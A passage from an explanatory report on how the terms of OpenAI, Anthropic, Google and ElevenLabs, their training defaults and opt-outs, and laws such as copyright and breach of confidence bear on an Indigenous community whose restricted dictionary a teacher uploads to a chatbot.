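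The companies have a good case for much of this. A chatbot has to copy a dictionary to turn it into lessons, and copying a text without permission can infringe copyright, so the service needs a licence. The ownership clause addresses the fear that a company might claim a novel or a business plan because its author pasted it into a chat. The phrase "as between" is accurate, because a company and one customer cannot settle whether anyone else owns a text. A clause declaring the teacher the sole owner of the dictionary would be worse for the community. A company also cannot judge who speaks for each of thousands of peoples. If it demanded proof of authority for every upload, using the service to correct a letter would become impractical. Google points out, fairly, that users can choose what they provide.

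This defence is strongest for processing a file to answer the person who sent it. It is weaker for the wider permission in the same terms to improve services and develop new ones, which the teacher's lessons do not require. It also does not explain why the terms do not mention restricted cultural material, since the companies already single out other kinds of content that a user may not be free to share. ElevenLabs bars health information protected by United States law, unless the customer has a special agreement. OpenAI bars users from submitting material that needs a government licence for export. In the terms for its developer service, Google tells people not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information to the unpaid version. The companies could just as easily ask users not to upload material that a community restricts. Some users would ignore the request, but a well-meaning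 teacher would at least learn that owning the copyright does not settle whether the material may be shared.

### Output and the community's own models

A community may later want a speech recogniser or translation tool that it controls. The rules on output would then matter, because all three of the large companies restrict the use of output to build AI models.

OpenAI forbids using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic forbids using its services to develop competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI models, which could mean all models or only competing ones. Google's general terms forbid using AI-generated content from its services to develop machine learning models or related technology, whether or not they compete with Google. The Gemini API terms for developers have a narrower ban on models that compete with Google's services, and Google gives a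 service's own terms priority where they conflict with the general terms.

The ban does not cover the dictionary itself, because it is input. But if the teacher asks a chatbot for ten example sentences for each of the 2,600 open entries, and fluent speakers correct them, the resulting 26,000 sentences began as output. They would be useful for training a small model, but Google's general terms would not let the community train on them. Under OpenAI's terms, the answer depends on whether a speech recogniser for a language with a few hundred speakers competes with OpenAI, and the terms do not define competition. OpenAI's business terms permit models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute them or sell them to others. That might cover an archive's private tool for sorting recordings by dialect, but probably not one it gives to local schools.

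Unless the teacher opts out, the company may train its models on the community's dictionary, but the community may not freely train its own model on what the chatbot made from that dictionary. Companies have an understandable reason for this ban, since a rival could otherwise copy an expensive model by collecting its answers. A language programme with one small model is hardly the kind of rival they are worried about, yet only Google's developer terms and OpenAI's terms clearly tie the ban to competition.

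A community that might someday build its own tools should keep machine-written sentences in a separate column from the start. The column also helps the teacher follow another rule, which bars users from passing off output as human writing, and it lets later learners see which sentences no native speaker composed.

### Who pays if somebody complains

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs when a third party brings a claim. The table shows how the three contracts would divide those costs for users in the United States if elders learned of the upload and took legal action against the AI company.

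| | Who must indemnify the company | Most the company will normally pay the user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Businesses and organisations | $100, or 12 months' fees if higher |
| Anthropic | Every user | $100, or six months' fees if higher |
| Google | Organisations and business users | $200, or 12 months' fees if higher |

With a personal ChatGPT account, the teacher owes OpenAI no indemnity, though the false warranty would still be a breach of contract. If the community's language centre opened the account, it must indemnify OpenAI against claims relating to its use of the service or its content. The centre could then have to pay OpenAI's lawyers to defend a claim brought by its own elders. A community organisation therefore has good reason to get advice before it accepts standard terms, even when it has every right to share the material.

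Google's terms define a consumer as someone using its services for personal purposes outside their trade or profession, and treat everyone else as a business user. A teacher preparing paid classes is probably a business user and would personally owe the indemnity Google requires of such users, although it covers only claims arising from unlawful use or a breach of the terms. Bodies that are legally exempt from such duties, such as the United Nations, keep their exemption under the terms. An Indigenous government that believes it is exempt should check whether this provision applies to it.

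Anthropic's terms require every user, whatever their status, to cover claims arising from their use of the service, their inputs, or a violation of anyone else's rights. The teacher would be personally exposed, at least on paper. Companies have little to gain from pursuing individual customers of modest means, so the larger risk in practice may be that a worried teacher keeps quiet about a mistake.

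Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI indemnifies businesses that build on its models against claims that output infringes intellectual property, with exceptions that depend partly on what the customer knew or should have known. This protects a company selling an app, but it does not help a person who typed in text they had no right to share.

The terms cap what a user can recover from the company. A teacher on a free account could recover at most $100 from OpenAI or Anthropic, and $200 from Google. For a teacher who had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap would be $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. The companies also exclude indirect losses, and the caps apply only as far as the law allows. Money cannot restore the secrecy of a ceremonial word, but the low cap removes one incentive for care, since under the contract the company would owe no more for losing control of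 the whole dictionary than for a minor billing dispute.

The community did not accept these terms, so the liability cap, warranty and indemnity should not ordinarily bind it. If it has a claim under general law, it can sue for the full amount, but finding such a claim is difficult. OpenAI's complaint procedure, for example, covers intellectual property, and anyone alleging copyright infringement must declare under penalty of perjury that they own the copyright or act for the owner. Elders whose authority comes from ceremony could not truthfully make that declaration.

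### When the terms change and when people disagree

A community might approve an upload under one set of terms and find different terms in force months later. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that materially harm users, and other changes apply as soon as it posts them. Google promises reasonable notice of material changes, except for new features and urgent cases. Anthropic treats continued use of the service after an update as agreement. ElevenLabs may give notice just by changing the date at the top of the page, and its changes normally apply at once.

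Some changes to terms are trivial. ConductAtlas records that Google's July 2026 terms, which replaced a version from May 2024, added wording about mobile data charges and medical information. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) made a more significant change. It gave consumers a choice about whether Anthropic could use their conversations to improve its models, though this did not apply to its business services. The new terms for European consumers took effect on 28 September, and Anthropic issued another version ten days later.

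Users who dislike a change to the terms can stop using the service, and Google advises them to remove their content too, but neither step recalls text that a company has already used. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* at least say that changes apply only to the future relationship, a sentence missing from the version for the rest of the world. OpenAI may also transfer its side of the agreement to a successor, while the user may not transfer theirs. The community should therefore save a dated copy of the terms on the day of any upload, and record which account was used and who approved the upload.

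OpenAI and ElevenLabs require disputes to go to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. OpenAI's process starts with a written notice and up to 60 days of informal discussion. An arbitrator, either a retired judge or a California lawyer, then hears the case, by video if possible. Small claims and requests for an order to stop intellectual property infringement can still go to court. Google and Anthropic have no arbitration clause and send disputes to courts in California.

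Arbitration under these terms is poorly suited to a collective grievance. OpenAI's terms rule out class and representative actions, and an arbitrator may grant only individual relief. If 25 or more people with the same lawyer bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration body groups them into batches, which saves money but still treats each person as a customer with a separate loss. A people's loss of control over its ceremonial language is hard to divide into individual losses. The community accepted no arbitration clause and would normally be free to go to court, but a language centre with its own account would have to arbitrate.

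Anthropic's terms outside Europe have users "waive any claims that may arise under the laws of other jurisdictions", meaning anywhere but California. Read literally, this waiver would make a Māori teacher give up claims under New Zealand law and a member of a Native American nation give up claims under that nation's law. A court might well refuse to enforce so broad a waiver, but that is not certain.

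A user's legal rights depend heavily on where they live. Norwegian law protects a Sámi speaker in Norway who uses ChatGPT for private study, and the speaker can go to a local court. OpenAI's European terms also set no dollar cap on liability for this use. If the same speaker uses the account for commercial or business purposes, an addendum restores the $100 cap and sends disputes to the courts of San Francisco.

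Outside Europe, ChatGPT users can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form, and ElevenLabs users can also opt out. Each company allows 30 days, which OpenAI counts from when the account was created. That period may end long before a community discovers that somebody has uploaded its dictionary.

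## When a user's text may be used for training

The consumer terms a teacher accepts let the company use the dictionary for its own purposes as well as to answer the teacher's questions. The terms usually grant this permission with the verbs "develop" and "improve", which don't refer specifically to AI models, so whether they cover training depends on the surrounding sentences.

Anthropic's consumer terms of February 2024 allowed it to use what people typed to improve its services and develop other products, but ruled out training on anything that was not publicly available, with two exceptions. The terms in force since October 2025 keep almost the same wording for that permission but add "including training our models, unless you opt out".

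OpenAI's consumer terms also allow training unless the user opts out, although training is named only in the opt-out clause. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers its Gemini chatbot, extends the same uses to the AI models behind Google's services. In its business agreement, however, OpenAI promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless they explicitly agree. Anyone checking an AI contract for a community should therefore look for a sentence about training or models.

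An AI company stores a user's chats, including any uploaded files, and removes some personal information before training on the material it selects. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company reduces the amount of personal information in its training datasets. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. At Google, people read a sample of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Filters for personal details will probably catch a phone number in an example sentence, but a ceremonial word contains no personal details for them to detect.

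### Zoom in August 2023

A vague clause of this kind in the terms of service of Zoom, the video-call company, caused a public dispute in August 2023. Reports appeared on 6 August that Zoom had reworded its terms ambiguously enough to allow it to train AI on users' data. After protests, Zoom began to correct the clause the next day, and by 11 August it had committed not to train AI on their data.

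In The Conversation, a researcher who works with Indigenous communities in North America explained why the episode was alarming. Over the previous three years, many communities had come to depend on Zoom for organising and activism because long distances and poor public transport made it hard to meet in person. Some of what they discussed was private or sacred, including teaching from Elders and Knowledge Keepers, who are trained in what they may share in a particular setting. Much of this knowledge is oral, so AI companies had little text to collect, but recordings of calls could give them material.

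The article reports no case of Zoom training a model on a community's meeting, and the company reversed itself within five days. The concern is still well founded because an Elder decides what to say based on who is present, and cannot account for a use that the company adds to its terms later. The researcher described the choice as "free choice versus free-to-leave", since a community that refuses the terms loses the service.

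### Anthropic's change in 2025

Under its 2024 terms, Anthropic trained on a private conversation only if the user had given feedback on it or the company had flagged it for a safety review. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also allowed training on conversations from users who had explicitly opted in. If a teacher pasted in a dictionary and did nothing else, it would therefore usually have stayed out of training.

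On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users had until 28 September to choose, a deadline the company extended to 8 October, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic argued that the data would make its models better at coding and reasoning, and its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations.

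Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opting in to opting out, which brought the company into line with other major AI providers. Wheeler's description is more useful because of how the choice appeared on screen. The website techyes reported that the pop-up had a large "Accept" button, with the training switch below it in smaller print and already set to "On". A user who pressed the button without reading further therefore agreed to the use of their data for training.

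The change affected only new or resumed chats, so conversations that users never reopened stayed under the old rule. But a teacher who had uploaded the dictionary in 2024 and returned to the same chat in 2026 for another lesson would have brought the old conversation under the new rule.

Anthropic also began keeping new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training. If the user refuses, the earlier 30-day period still applies. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic will not use it for future training.

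Anthropic may train on feedback and flagged conversations even if a user has opted out of training. Its *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user presses the thumbs up or thumbs down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's identity, and may train on it. In 2024, Anthropic could use flagged conversations to detect violations and enforce its rules, including by training models for its trust and safety team. The current terms also let it train on them to "advance our safety research".

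### Consumer and business terms compared

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* shows that training is on by default for personal accounts, both free and paid (Plus and Pro). Anthropic's business contract has a separate training policy, which leaves training off. Under Google's developer terms, whether text may be used for training depends on whether the user pays, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* shows that this was still the case in 2026.

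| Account and date | Default | How to refuse | What refusal does not cover | How long the company keeps the text | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal (terms of January 2026, settings as of November 2026) | Training on | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Rated conversations; some special-access sessions; voice and the coding tool Codex have extra settings | Saved chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions; temporary chats up to 30 days | Authorised staff and contractors |
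| OpenAI, business and education (agreement of May 2025, defaults as of November 2026) | Training off | No action needed | Feedback; data the organisation chooses to share | Depends on the organisation's settings; up to 30 days after the contract ends, with exceptions | OpenAI where the service, the law or abuse prevention requires it; some administrators |
| Anthropic, personal (terms of October 2025) | Training on unless the user opts out | Turn off the training setting, or use an incognito chat | Rated and flagged conversations | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off; rated chats up to five years | Safety reviewers, for flagged chats |
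| Anthropic, business and education (exclusion from training announced August 2025) | Training off | No action needed | Rated conversations and bug reports | Rated chats up to five years | The organisation's administrators; Anthropic, for rated chats |
| Google, personal Gemini account (notice of October 2026) | Training on while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat | Feedback; safety review; making anonymised data | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off; reviewed chats up to three years | Human reviewers, including contractors |
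| Google, developer service (terms of May 2024, division still in place in 2026) | Training on if unpaid, off if paid | Use the paid service | Feedback, which falls under other terms | Paid: Google may store it briefly | Unpaid: human reviewers |

A newer version of OpenAI's business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, so an organisation should check the clauses in the copy it signs. Google applies its paid developer terms even to unpaid use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A work or school Google account may have different rules from a personal one.

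### Human reviewers and Google's warning

Google warns users, "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The warning also covers anything they wouldn't want Google to use to improve its services. OpenAI gives similar advice about sensitive information. If the teacher takes these warnings literally, the 40 ceremonial entries should never go into either chatbot. But people tend to think of passwords and medical records as confidential, and a teacher may not think of a dictionary as confidential.

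OpenAI limits staff access to users' text to four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters and improving its models. A user who refuses model training rules out only the last of these. The company logs all access, and staff must complete privacy training first. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, look at a subset of chats. Turning off Keep activity stops review that is meant to improve the services, but people may still read chats to protect Google, its users or the public.

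Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before it goes to outside reviewers. This protects the teacher's privacy but doesn't help the community, because the restricted words are still in the text. It also makes the words harder to delete. Because Google no longer connects reviewed chats to the account, it keeps them for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. OpenAI promises to delete cleared chats within 30 days, with a similar exception for text it has already separated from the user's identity.

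By default, Google doesn't use recordings of a user's voice to improve its services, but it does use transcripts of spoken conversations when the Keep activity setting is on. If the teacher reads a ceremonial word aloud to Gemini, the recording stays out of training unless the teacher changes a setting, but the transcript may be used.

### The example dictionary in five cases

Suppose the teacher uploads the whole file of 3,000 entries to make lessons, including the 40 ceremonial ones. The company receives a copy in all five cases, but what it may do with that copy differs from case to case.

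On a personal account with the default settings, the 40 entries become eligible for training. OpenAI may use them without further action by the teacher, Anthropic may keep them for five years, and Google may select the chat for human review. A model still may not learn the words, since the company may never pick that conversation. If the teacher opts out a month later, OpenAI will leave new conversations out of training but does not promise to leave out the old one. The teacher would also need to delete the chat, and even that would be too late if the company had already trained on it.

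If the teacher switches training off before uploading the 40 entries, none of the three companies will normally train on them. The entries remain in the teacher's ChatGPT history until somebody deletes them, because OpenAI's training switch does not affect saved chats. Anthropic applies its 30-day period, and Google keeps the chat for 72 hours. Google also says its settings do not control whether it makes anonymised data from chats to improve its services. Anonymising removes links to a person, so it may leave a ceremonial entry unchanged. Google does not say whether a dictionary entry could end up in that data, so a community would be unwise to assume that it could not.

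A teacher who has switched training off but then **rates a reply** loses most of that protection. A thumbs up for a good lesson allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, including the file, and Anthropic stores that conversation for up to five years. Google's rule is broader, because even with Keep activity off, feedback can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats and their uploads as context. A teacher who uploads the dictionary at nine in the morning and rates an answer about a recipe at eight in the evening could therefore send the 40 entries to Google's reviewers, who may keep them for three years. Many people rate replies out of politeness, so it is easy to lose the benefit of an opt-out by accident.

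The teacher has the least control over text flagged for a safety review. An automated system might misread an entry about a poisonous plant, or a story containing violence, as a request for something dangerous. Anthropic may then use the conversation to train its safety models even though the teacher has refused training. OpenAI's staff may read it to investigate abuse, and Google's reviewers may read it for similar reasons. aggregoctt's *Anthropic users face a new choice* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic could keep flagged chats for up to two years. A model that only detects harmful content is less likely than a chatbot to repeat a ceremonial word to a stranger, but Anthropic's current wording on safety research is not limited to such models. Flagging is probably rare for a dictionary, but even a small chance that nobody can opt out of may be too much for the 40 entries.

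On a **business account** opened by the community's language centre, the companies do not train on the 40 entries by default, so no individual has to remember a setting. OpenAI must also delete the centre's content within 30 days of the agreement ending, unless the law requires otherwise, the centre has agreed to something else, or the content was abusive. This is the best of the five cases, but it still has gaps. Ratings remain an exception to the no-training default at Anthropic, and the OpenAI agreement lets the company use feedback without restriction. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can disable the rating buttons for everyone, and a language centre should do so before anyone uploads a file. It should also control who can change the data settings, because organisations can choose to share their data with OpenAI for training.

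Administrators can create a different problem. OpenAI says that administrators on ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to open, share and remove members' content. If the centre's administrator is a woman and some of the ceremonial entries are for initiated men, the account would break the community's rule even if no outsider read the entries.

ChatGPT for Teachers falls between the personal and business cases. OpenAI promises not to use the content to develop or improve its services, as it does for businesses. However, the school still has access to the account. The teacher also needs the school's authorisation to accept the terms, but this is separate from the community's authorisation.

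### What switching training off achieves

Switching training off takes a minute and is worthwhile because it prevents the one use that nobody can reverse. A personal account with training off and the rating buttons unused is a reasonable choice for the 2,600 entries that the teacher already shares with any learner, provided the community is content for an AI company to process them.

Turning off training does not prevent disclosure, because the company has the words as soon as the teacher uploads them. If only initiated people may read an entry, a reviewer or support engineer who opens the chat breaks that rule, even if no model trains on the entry. If nobody opens the chat, people may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. One community might treat a brief copy on a server like a letter passing through a sorting office, while another might object to the copy itself, as the leaders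 at Jemez object to any writing of Towa.

Opt-outs also apply to only one account at a time. If 20 learners have copies of the dictionary and 19 switch training off, the twentieth can still supply all 3,000 entries for training. That learner may not have decided anything, because training is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts. This is hard to reconcile with free, prior and informed consent. An opt-in default would at least require the twentieth learner to choose to allow training, though that person would still be deciding alone for everyone else.

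The companies have some reason to prefer opt-outs. People rarely change default settings, so an opt-in would leave the companies with far fewer conversations to train on. Some communities might like chatbots to handle their everyday language better, and would gladly contribute the 2,600 open entries. But the controls apply to an account or a chat, and no company in the table lets a user mark 400 entries in a file as off limits, so the teacher has to separate them before the upload.

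Using other ChatGPT features can license the text to OpenAI and to other users, even with training off. Users can build a custom version of the chatbot, called a GPT, and add their own files to it. If the teacher attaches the dictionary to a vocabulary tutor and shares the tutor with a class, OpenAI receives an irrevocable, worldwide licence to copy, modify and distribute the dictionary. Anyone using the tutor receives a licence to copy and adapt whatever parts of the dictionary appear in its answers.

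For the 360 members-only entries, a business account may be acceptable if a body chosen by the community holds it, ratings are disabled, and only people who may see the material have access. The community should decide knowing that the company's staff can still read the text in some circumstances. The 40 ceremonial entries should stay out of every account described above unless the people responsible for them have expressly agreed to the disclosure. Running a model on the community's own computers would avoid that disclosure.

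A teacher who has uploaded the wrong file should switch training off, then delete the conversation, and tell the people responsible for the entries. Pressing thumbs down and typing a deletion request counts as feedback, which can lead the company to keep the whole conversation for years. Any request to the company should go through its privacy form or email address and identify the chat by date and account, without repeating the restricted words.

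## What the law protects when the terms do not

A community whose words are held by an AI company usually has no contract with that company, so it has to rely on general law. The laws that bind companies mostly protect authors, publishers and people who share secrets. Some instruments do recognise a people's authority over its language, but they mostly bind governments.

| Legal tool | Who can use it | Does it bind an AI company? |
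|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Whoever owns the copyright in a particular text or recording | Yes, subject to fair use in the United States and text-mining rules in Europe |
| Breach of confidence | People who shared a secret in confidence | Possibly, once the company knows or should know that the material is secret |
| A website's terms of use | The website's operator | Only if the company accepted them, and not always then |
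| Tribal codes | Tribal governments in the United States | Rarely, unless the company has dealings with the tribe |
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples | Indigenous peoples, in claims on states | No |
| Waitangi Tribunal findings | Māori, in claims on the New Zealand Crown | No |
| WIPO's 2024 treaty | States that join it | No, and it concerns patents |
| Australia's planned cultural law | Nobody until Parliament passes it | Not yet |

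### Copyright in a dictionary and in old recordings

Copyright protects an original text or recording for a limited time. It doesn't cover a language's words, sounds or grammar, however few people know them. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in an alphabetical list of names and numbers, because copyright requires some original selection, arrangement or wording. The example sentences in the teacher's dictionary would meet that requirement. The 40 ceremonial words are the most important entries, but a plain list of them with one-word translations would have little or no protection.

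Rights in a recording usually belong first to the person who made it or paid for it. The speaker may have a share or nothing, depending on the country and on what the two agreed. An archive may own the tape with or without the copyright. A community that wants to act against a company over old recordings may therefore need a collector's heirs or a university to bring the case, and nobody can bring it once the copyright expires.

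A legal paper by the Australian law firm Terri Janke and Company sums up the position in a heading, "No special protection of secret and sacred knowledge". Gibson explains in *The National Encroachment Upon Community Space* that intellectual property law protects individual owners and their right to exploit a work commercially, whereas Indigenous groups generally want to preserve the significance of a practice and limit who learns about it.

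In *Yumbulul v Reserve Bank of Australia* (1991), an Aboriginal artist had licensed the design of a sacred pole, which the bank then reproduced on a commemorative ten-dollar note. People in his community objected, and he sued, saying he had misunderstood the licence. He lost, although the judge acknowledged that copyright law did not adequately recognise a community's claim over works of communal origin. The teacher who uploads the dictionary is in much the same position as the artist.

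The Federal Court of Australia went further in 1998, in *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles*. A company had imported and sold clothing fabric printed with a copy of a painting in which John Bulun Bulun had used ritual knowledge belonging to the Ganalbingu people. The judge rejected the clan's claim to co-own the copyright but found that the artist owed the clan a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty. The artist could not exploit the painting in ways that broke the clan's law, and he had to act against people who copied it. Bulun Bulun had already sued, so the clan needed no further order.

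An Australian community could argue that the teacher owes it the same duty for the restricted entries. The argument is good where the teacher wrote those entries down on conditions the community set, and much weaker for ordinary vocabulary. The claim would be against the teacher. The AI company would be involved only if the teacher sued it for infringement, or if the community did so because the teacher failed to act.

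### Palawa kani and Wikipedia

The best-known attempt to use copyright to protect a whole language comes from Tasmania. Workers at the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre reconstructed a language called palawa kani from six to 12 extinct languages. The Centre's policy was to keep palawa kani within the Aboriginal community until Aboriginal people were competent in it. When an article about the language appeared on Wikipedia, the Centre asked for the article's removal. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, refused and described the request in its first transparency report in 2014.

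The two sides describe different disputes. The Foundation saw the case as an institution claiming to own an entire language, and Language Magazine's *Wikipedia Rejects Copyright Claims to palawa kani* presents it the same way. In Global Voices' *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language* (2017), Reynolds, speaking for the palawa kani programme, called the Wikipedia article unauthorised and mostly incorrect, and objected that somebody had copied parts of it without permission from materials the programme had made for the Aboriginal community.

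The Foundation was right that copyright does not cover a language, even one reconstructed from old records. If it did, the owner could stop people from speaking the language. The complaint about copied materials is an ordinary copyright claim. To decide it, a court would compare the article with the programme's worksheets to see whether the article took original sentences and explanations or only words and facts. No court ruled on the claim to the language or the claim about copied materials, so the case shows how a website responds to a complaint but sets no legal precedent. The objection that the article was inaccurate is also not a copyright matter, because inaccuracy without copying is not infringement.

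An AI company could give the same reply. Copyright gives the community no claim to new sentences that a chatbot produces in the language, but the copyright owner could argue infringement if the chatbot reproduces the teacher's example sentences word for word. Wikipedia publishes its articles under an open licence and AI developers commonly train on them, so any material the article took from the programme has probably been used to train several models.

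### Fair use in American courts

Even a community that owns the copyright may lose in an American court if the company's copying was fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the company took, and the effect on the market for the work.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training AI models on books was fair use in the cases before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup allowed the training but not the permanent library of pirated books that Anthropic had built. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their market, and warned that similar copying would often be illegal.

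*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair use defence by ROSS Intelligence. The company had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival service. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether fair use covers training chatbots remains open. The combined suits by authors and publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

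A company that trained a vocabulary app on the teacher's dictionary and sold it to the same learners would look a lot like ROSS. A general chatbot trained on the dictionary as one document among millions would look more like the California cases. The teacher would struggle to show a lost market for 2,600 entries that the school gives away. None of the four fair use factors concerns whether a text is sacred. Secrecy helps indirectly, because in *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985) the Supreme Court treated a work's unpublished status as a strong point against fair use. The copyright claim could therefore be stronger for sentences in the 400 restricted entries than for those in the open ones.

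Small publishers face another obstacle. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covered only books that had an ISBN or an Amazon equivalent and had been registered in time with the US Copyright Office. A dictionary that a school photocopied for its pupils would normally have neither a book number nor a registration. The owner of an American work must also register it before suing for infringement. Registration is cheap and makes sense for the open entries, but it normally requires sending the office a copy of the work, so it is a poor choice for ceremonial ones.

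### Website terms and the European opt-out

A website can ban AI training in its terms of use, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. American courts generally enforce terms that a visitor accepted by ticking a box or opening an account. They are more reluctant to enforce terms that are merely linked at the bottom of a public page.

In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid a scraping company from collecting public pages while logged out. A few months later, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, another California judge dismissed claims that X, formerly Twitter, had based on its terms. He reasoned that X did not own its users' posts and could not use a contract to give itself a copyright in them. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), however, the court found that hiQ had broken a user agreement it had accepted.

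If the school wants enforceable terms, it should put the 2,600 entries behind a login and require every visitor to accept the terms. Only the school could then enforce them, so the community would need the school's cooperation. The same problem arises with the audio Bibles that Meta scraped. If Meta broke the publisher's terms, the publisher could complain, but not the people whose voices Meta used.

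The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to mine it for data unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Online, the reservation should be machine-readable, so a written notice on the page may not be enough. Research organisations may mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Any community body that runs its own website should therefore reserve its rights there. But only the copyright owner can do this, so a people whose words are in a notebook to which a university holds the copyright has to ask the university to opt out.

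### Breach of confidence and the Pitjantjatjara cases

The law of confidence protects a secret because of how someone received it, even if the secret is not original or written down. English and Australian courts use a test from *Coco v A.N. Clark* (1969). The information must be confidential, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imposed a duty to keep it secret, and the recipient must have used it without authority.

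*Foster v Mountford* applied this to sacred knowledge. Charles Mountford, an Australian anthropologist, learned about secret ceremonies from Pitjantjatjara men in the 1930s and 1940s and described and pictured them in *Nomads of the Australian Desert* (1976). According to Wikipedia's *Charles P. Mountford*, members of the Pitjantjatjara Council quickly asked the Northern Territory's Supreme Court to stop the book's publication there, arguing that the men had shared the knowledge in confidence. Justice Muirhead granted the order, which also bound the publisher, Rigby. The feared harm to the community was religious and social, not financial, and would arise if women, children and uninitiated men saw the material.

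Antons (2009) describes *Foster v Mountford* as the first Australian decision to take account of Aboriginal customary ideas of secrecy, and notes that few court cases anywhere have examined violations of such secrecy. The decision was a temporary order from a single judge and applied only in the Northern Territory.

A second case about Mountford's material is in some ways more useful against a company. Howie (1982), in *Pitjantjatjara Council Inc and Peter Nganingu v John Lowe and Lyn Bender*, describes a planned auction of more than 1,000 of his slides after his death, more than 100 of which showed secret ceremonies. On 25 March 1982 the Council's representatives applied in Melbourne for an order against the owner and the auctioneer, neither of whom had received the secrets from Pitjantjatjara men. The court ordered them to hand over the relevant slides to a court official, and the Council's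 representatives picked out the secret ones. The court later declared that those slides belonged to the Council on behalf of the Pitjantjatjara, Yankuntjatjara and Ngaanyatjara peoples. Howie records the orders without the judge's reasons, so it is hard to know how far a later court would follow them.

If an Australian community learned that the teacher had uploaded the 40 ceremonial entries to a chatbot, it would have to prove several things before a court would act against the AI company.

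The community would first have to identify the secret precisely, as the High Court of Australia required in *O'Brien v Komesaroff* (1982), because a judge can't forbid the use of something undefined. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Problems of Secrecy*, from its work on Aboriginal customary law, recognises that people may have to choose between disclosing secret information and going without legal protection. The 1982 procedure suggests a way to limit that disclosure. A court could order the company to deliver the stored conversation under seal, and the right elders could identify the entries without reading them aloud in open court.

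The words would also still have to be secret. They could qualify even if every initiated man in the community knew them, but the claim would be much weaker if a university had put an old field notebook containing them on its website.

The hardest thing to prove would be what the company knew. The community must show that a reasonable recipient would have realised the information was confidential, but software processed this file without anyone reading it. The company could add that it had told users not to enter confidential information, as Google does, and so never agreed to keep anything secret. The community could answer that a company cannot claim ignorance once it has notice. A heading such as "for initiated men only" at the top of the file would help, and so would a letter to the company as soon as the community discovers the upload.

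A scraper would have received nothing from the community directly. Doyles Arbitration Lawyers' *Franklin v Giddins* summarises an Australian case in which a man stole budwood from a grower's new variety of nectarine and began selling the fruit. The court held that he owed a duty of confidence although the grower had never confided in him, and ordered him to give up the budwood. However, he knew he was stealing, whereas a crawler collects whatever a public page contains. Even unlawful collection may not justify an order over the information obtained. In a judgment discussed in IPwars' *Is there a Lenah Game Meats constructive trust?* (2025), Justice Snaden noted High Court authority that a crime or a tort might not be enough by itself.

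If the community won, a judge could order the company to delete the conversation and stop using it. The court in the 1982 case could hand over a set of slides, but nothing equivalent can be returned once a model has been trained, so a community would do best to apply to the court before training.

The claim against the teacher is easier to make because the teacher knew the rule and learned the words from people who expected secrecy. Some communities will feel that suing a member is worse than the upload, and their own ways of handling the breach may be better than a court's.

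American law is less promising. Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because it is not widely known. In *Religious Technology Center v. Wollersheim* (1986), a federal appeals court declined to treat the Church of Scientology's restricted texts as trade secrets because the value the Church claimed for them was spiritual. A Pueblo that has never sold its ceremonial language could face the same objection.

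### Tribal codes and contracts in the United States

Tribal Nations in the United States are governments that make and enforce their own laws, so they can write a community's rule about language into law, which a language committee elsewhere usually can't do. Leeds, Phillips and Bledsoe Downes, in *Proactive Solutions in Implementing Tribal Digital Sovereignty*, urge tribes to adopt such laws soon, because companies otherwise assume that state or federal law applies. They point out that voluntary principles such as CARE have no legal force of their own. A company can announce that it follows them while profiting from tribal data.

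Their article includes model wording for an AI code that would forbid using a tribe's languages, ceremonies, songs and traditional knowledge in AI training data without "explicit Tribal Council approval and benefit-sharing agreements". They also suggest thresholds for applying tribal law to a company, such as collecting data from 25 or more tribal citizens, doing more than $50,000 of digital business a year in tribal territory, or storing any of the tribal government's data. Codes would work alongside contracts, agreements over cables and other infrastructure, and a register of businesses that operate on tribal land or online within it. They estimate that most tribes could have basic versions of all four within 12 months.

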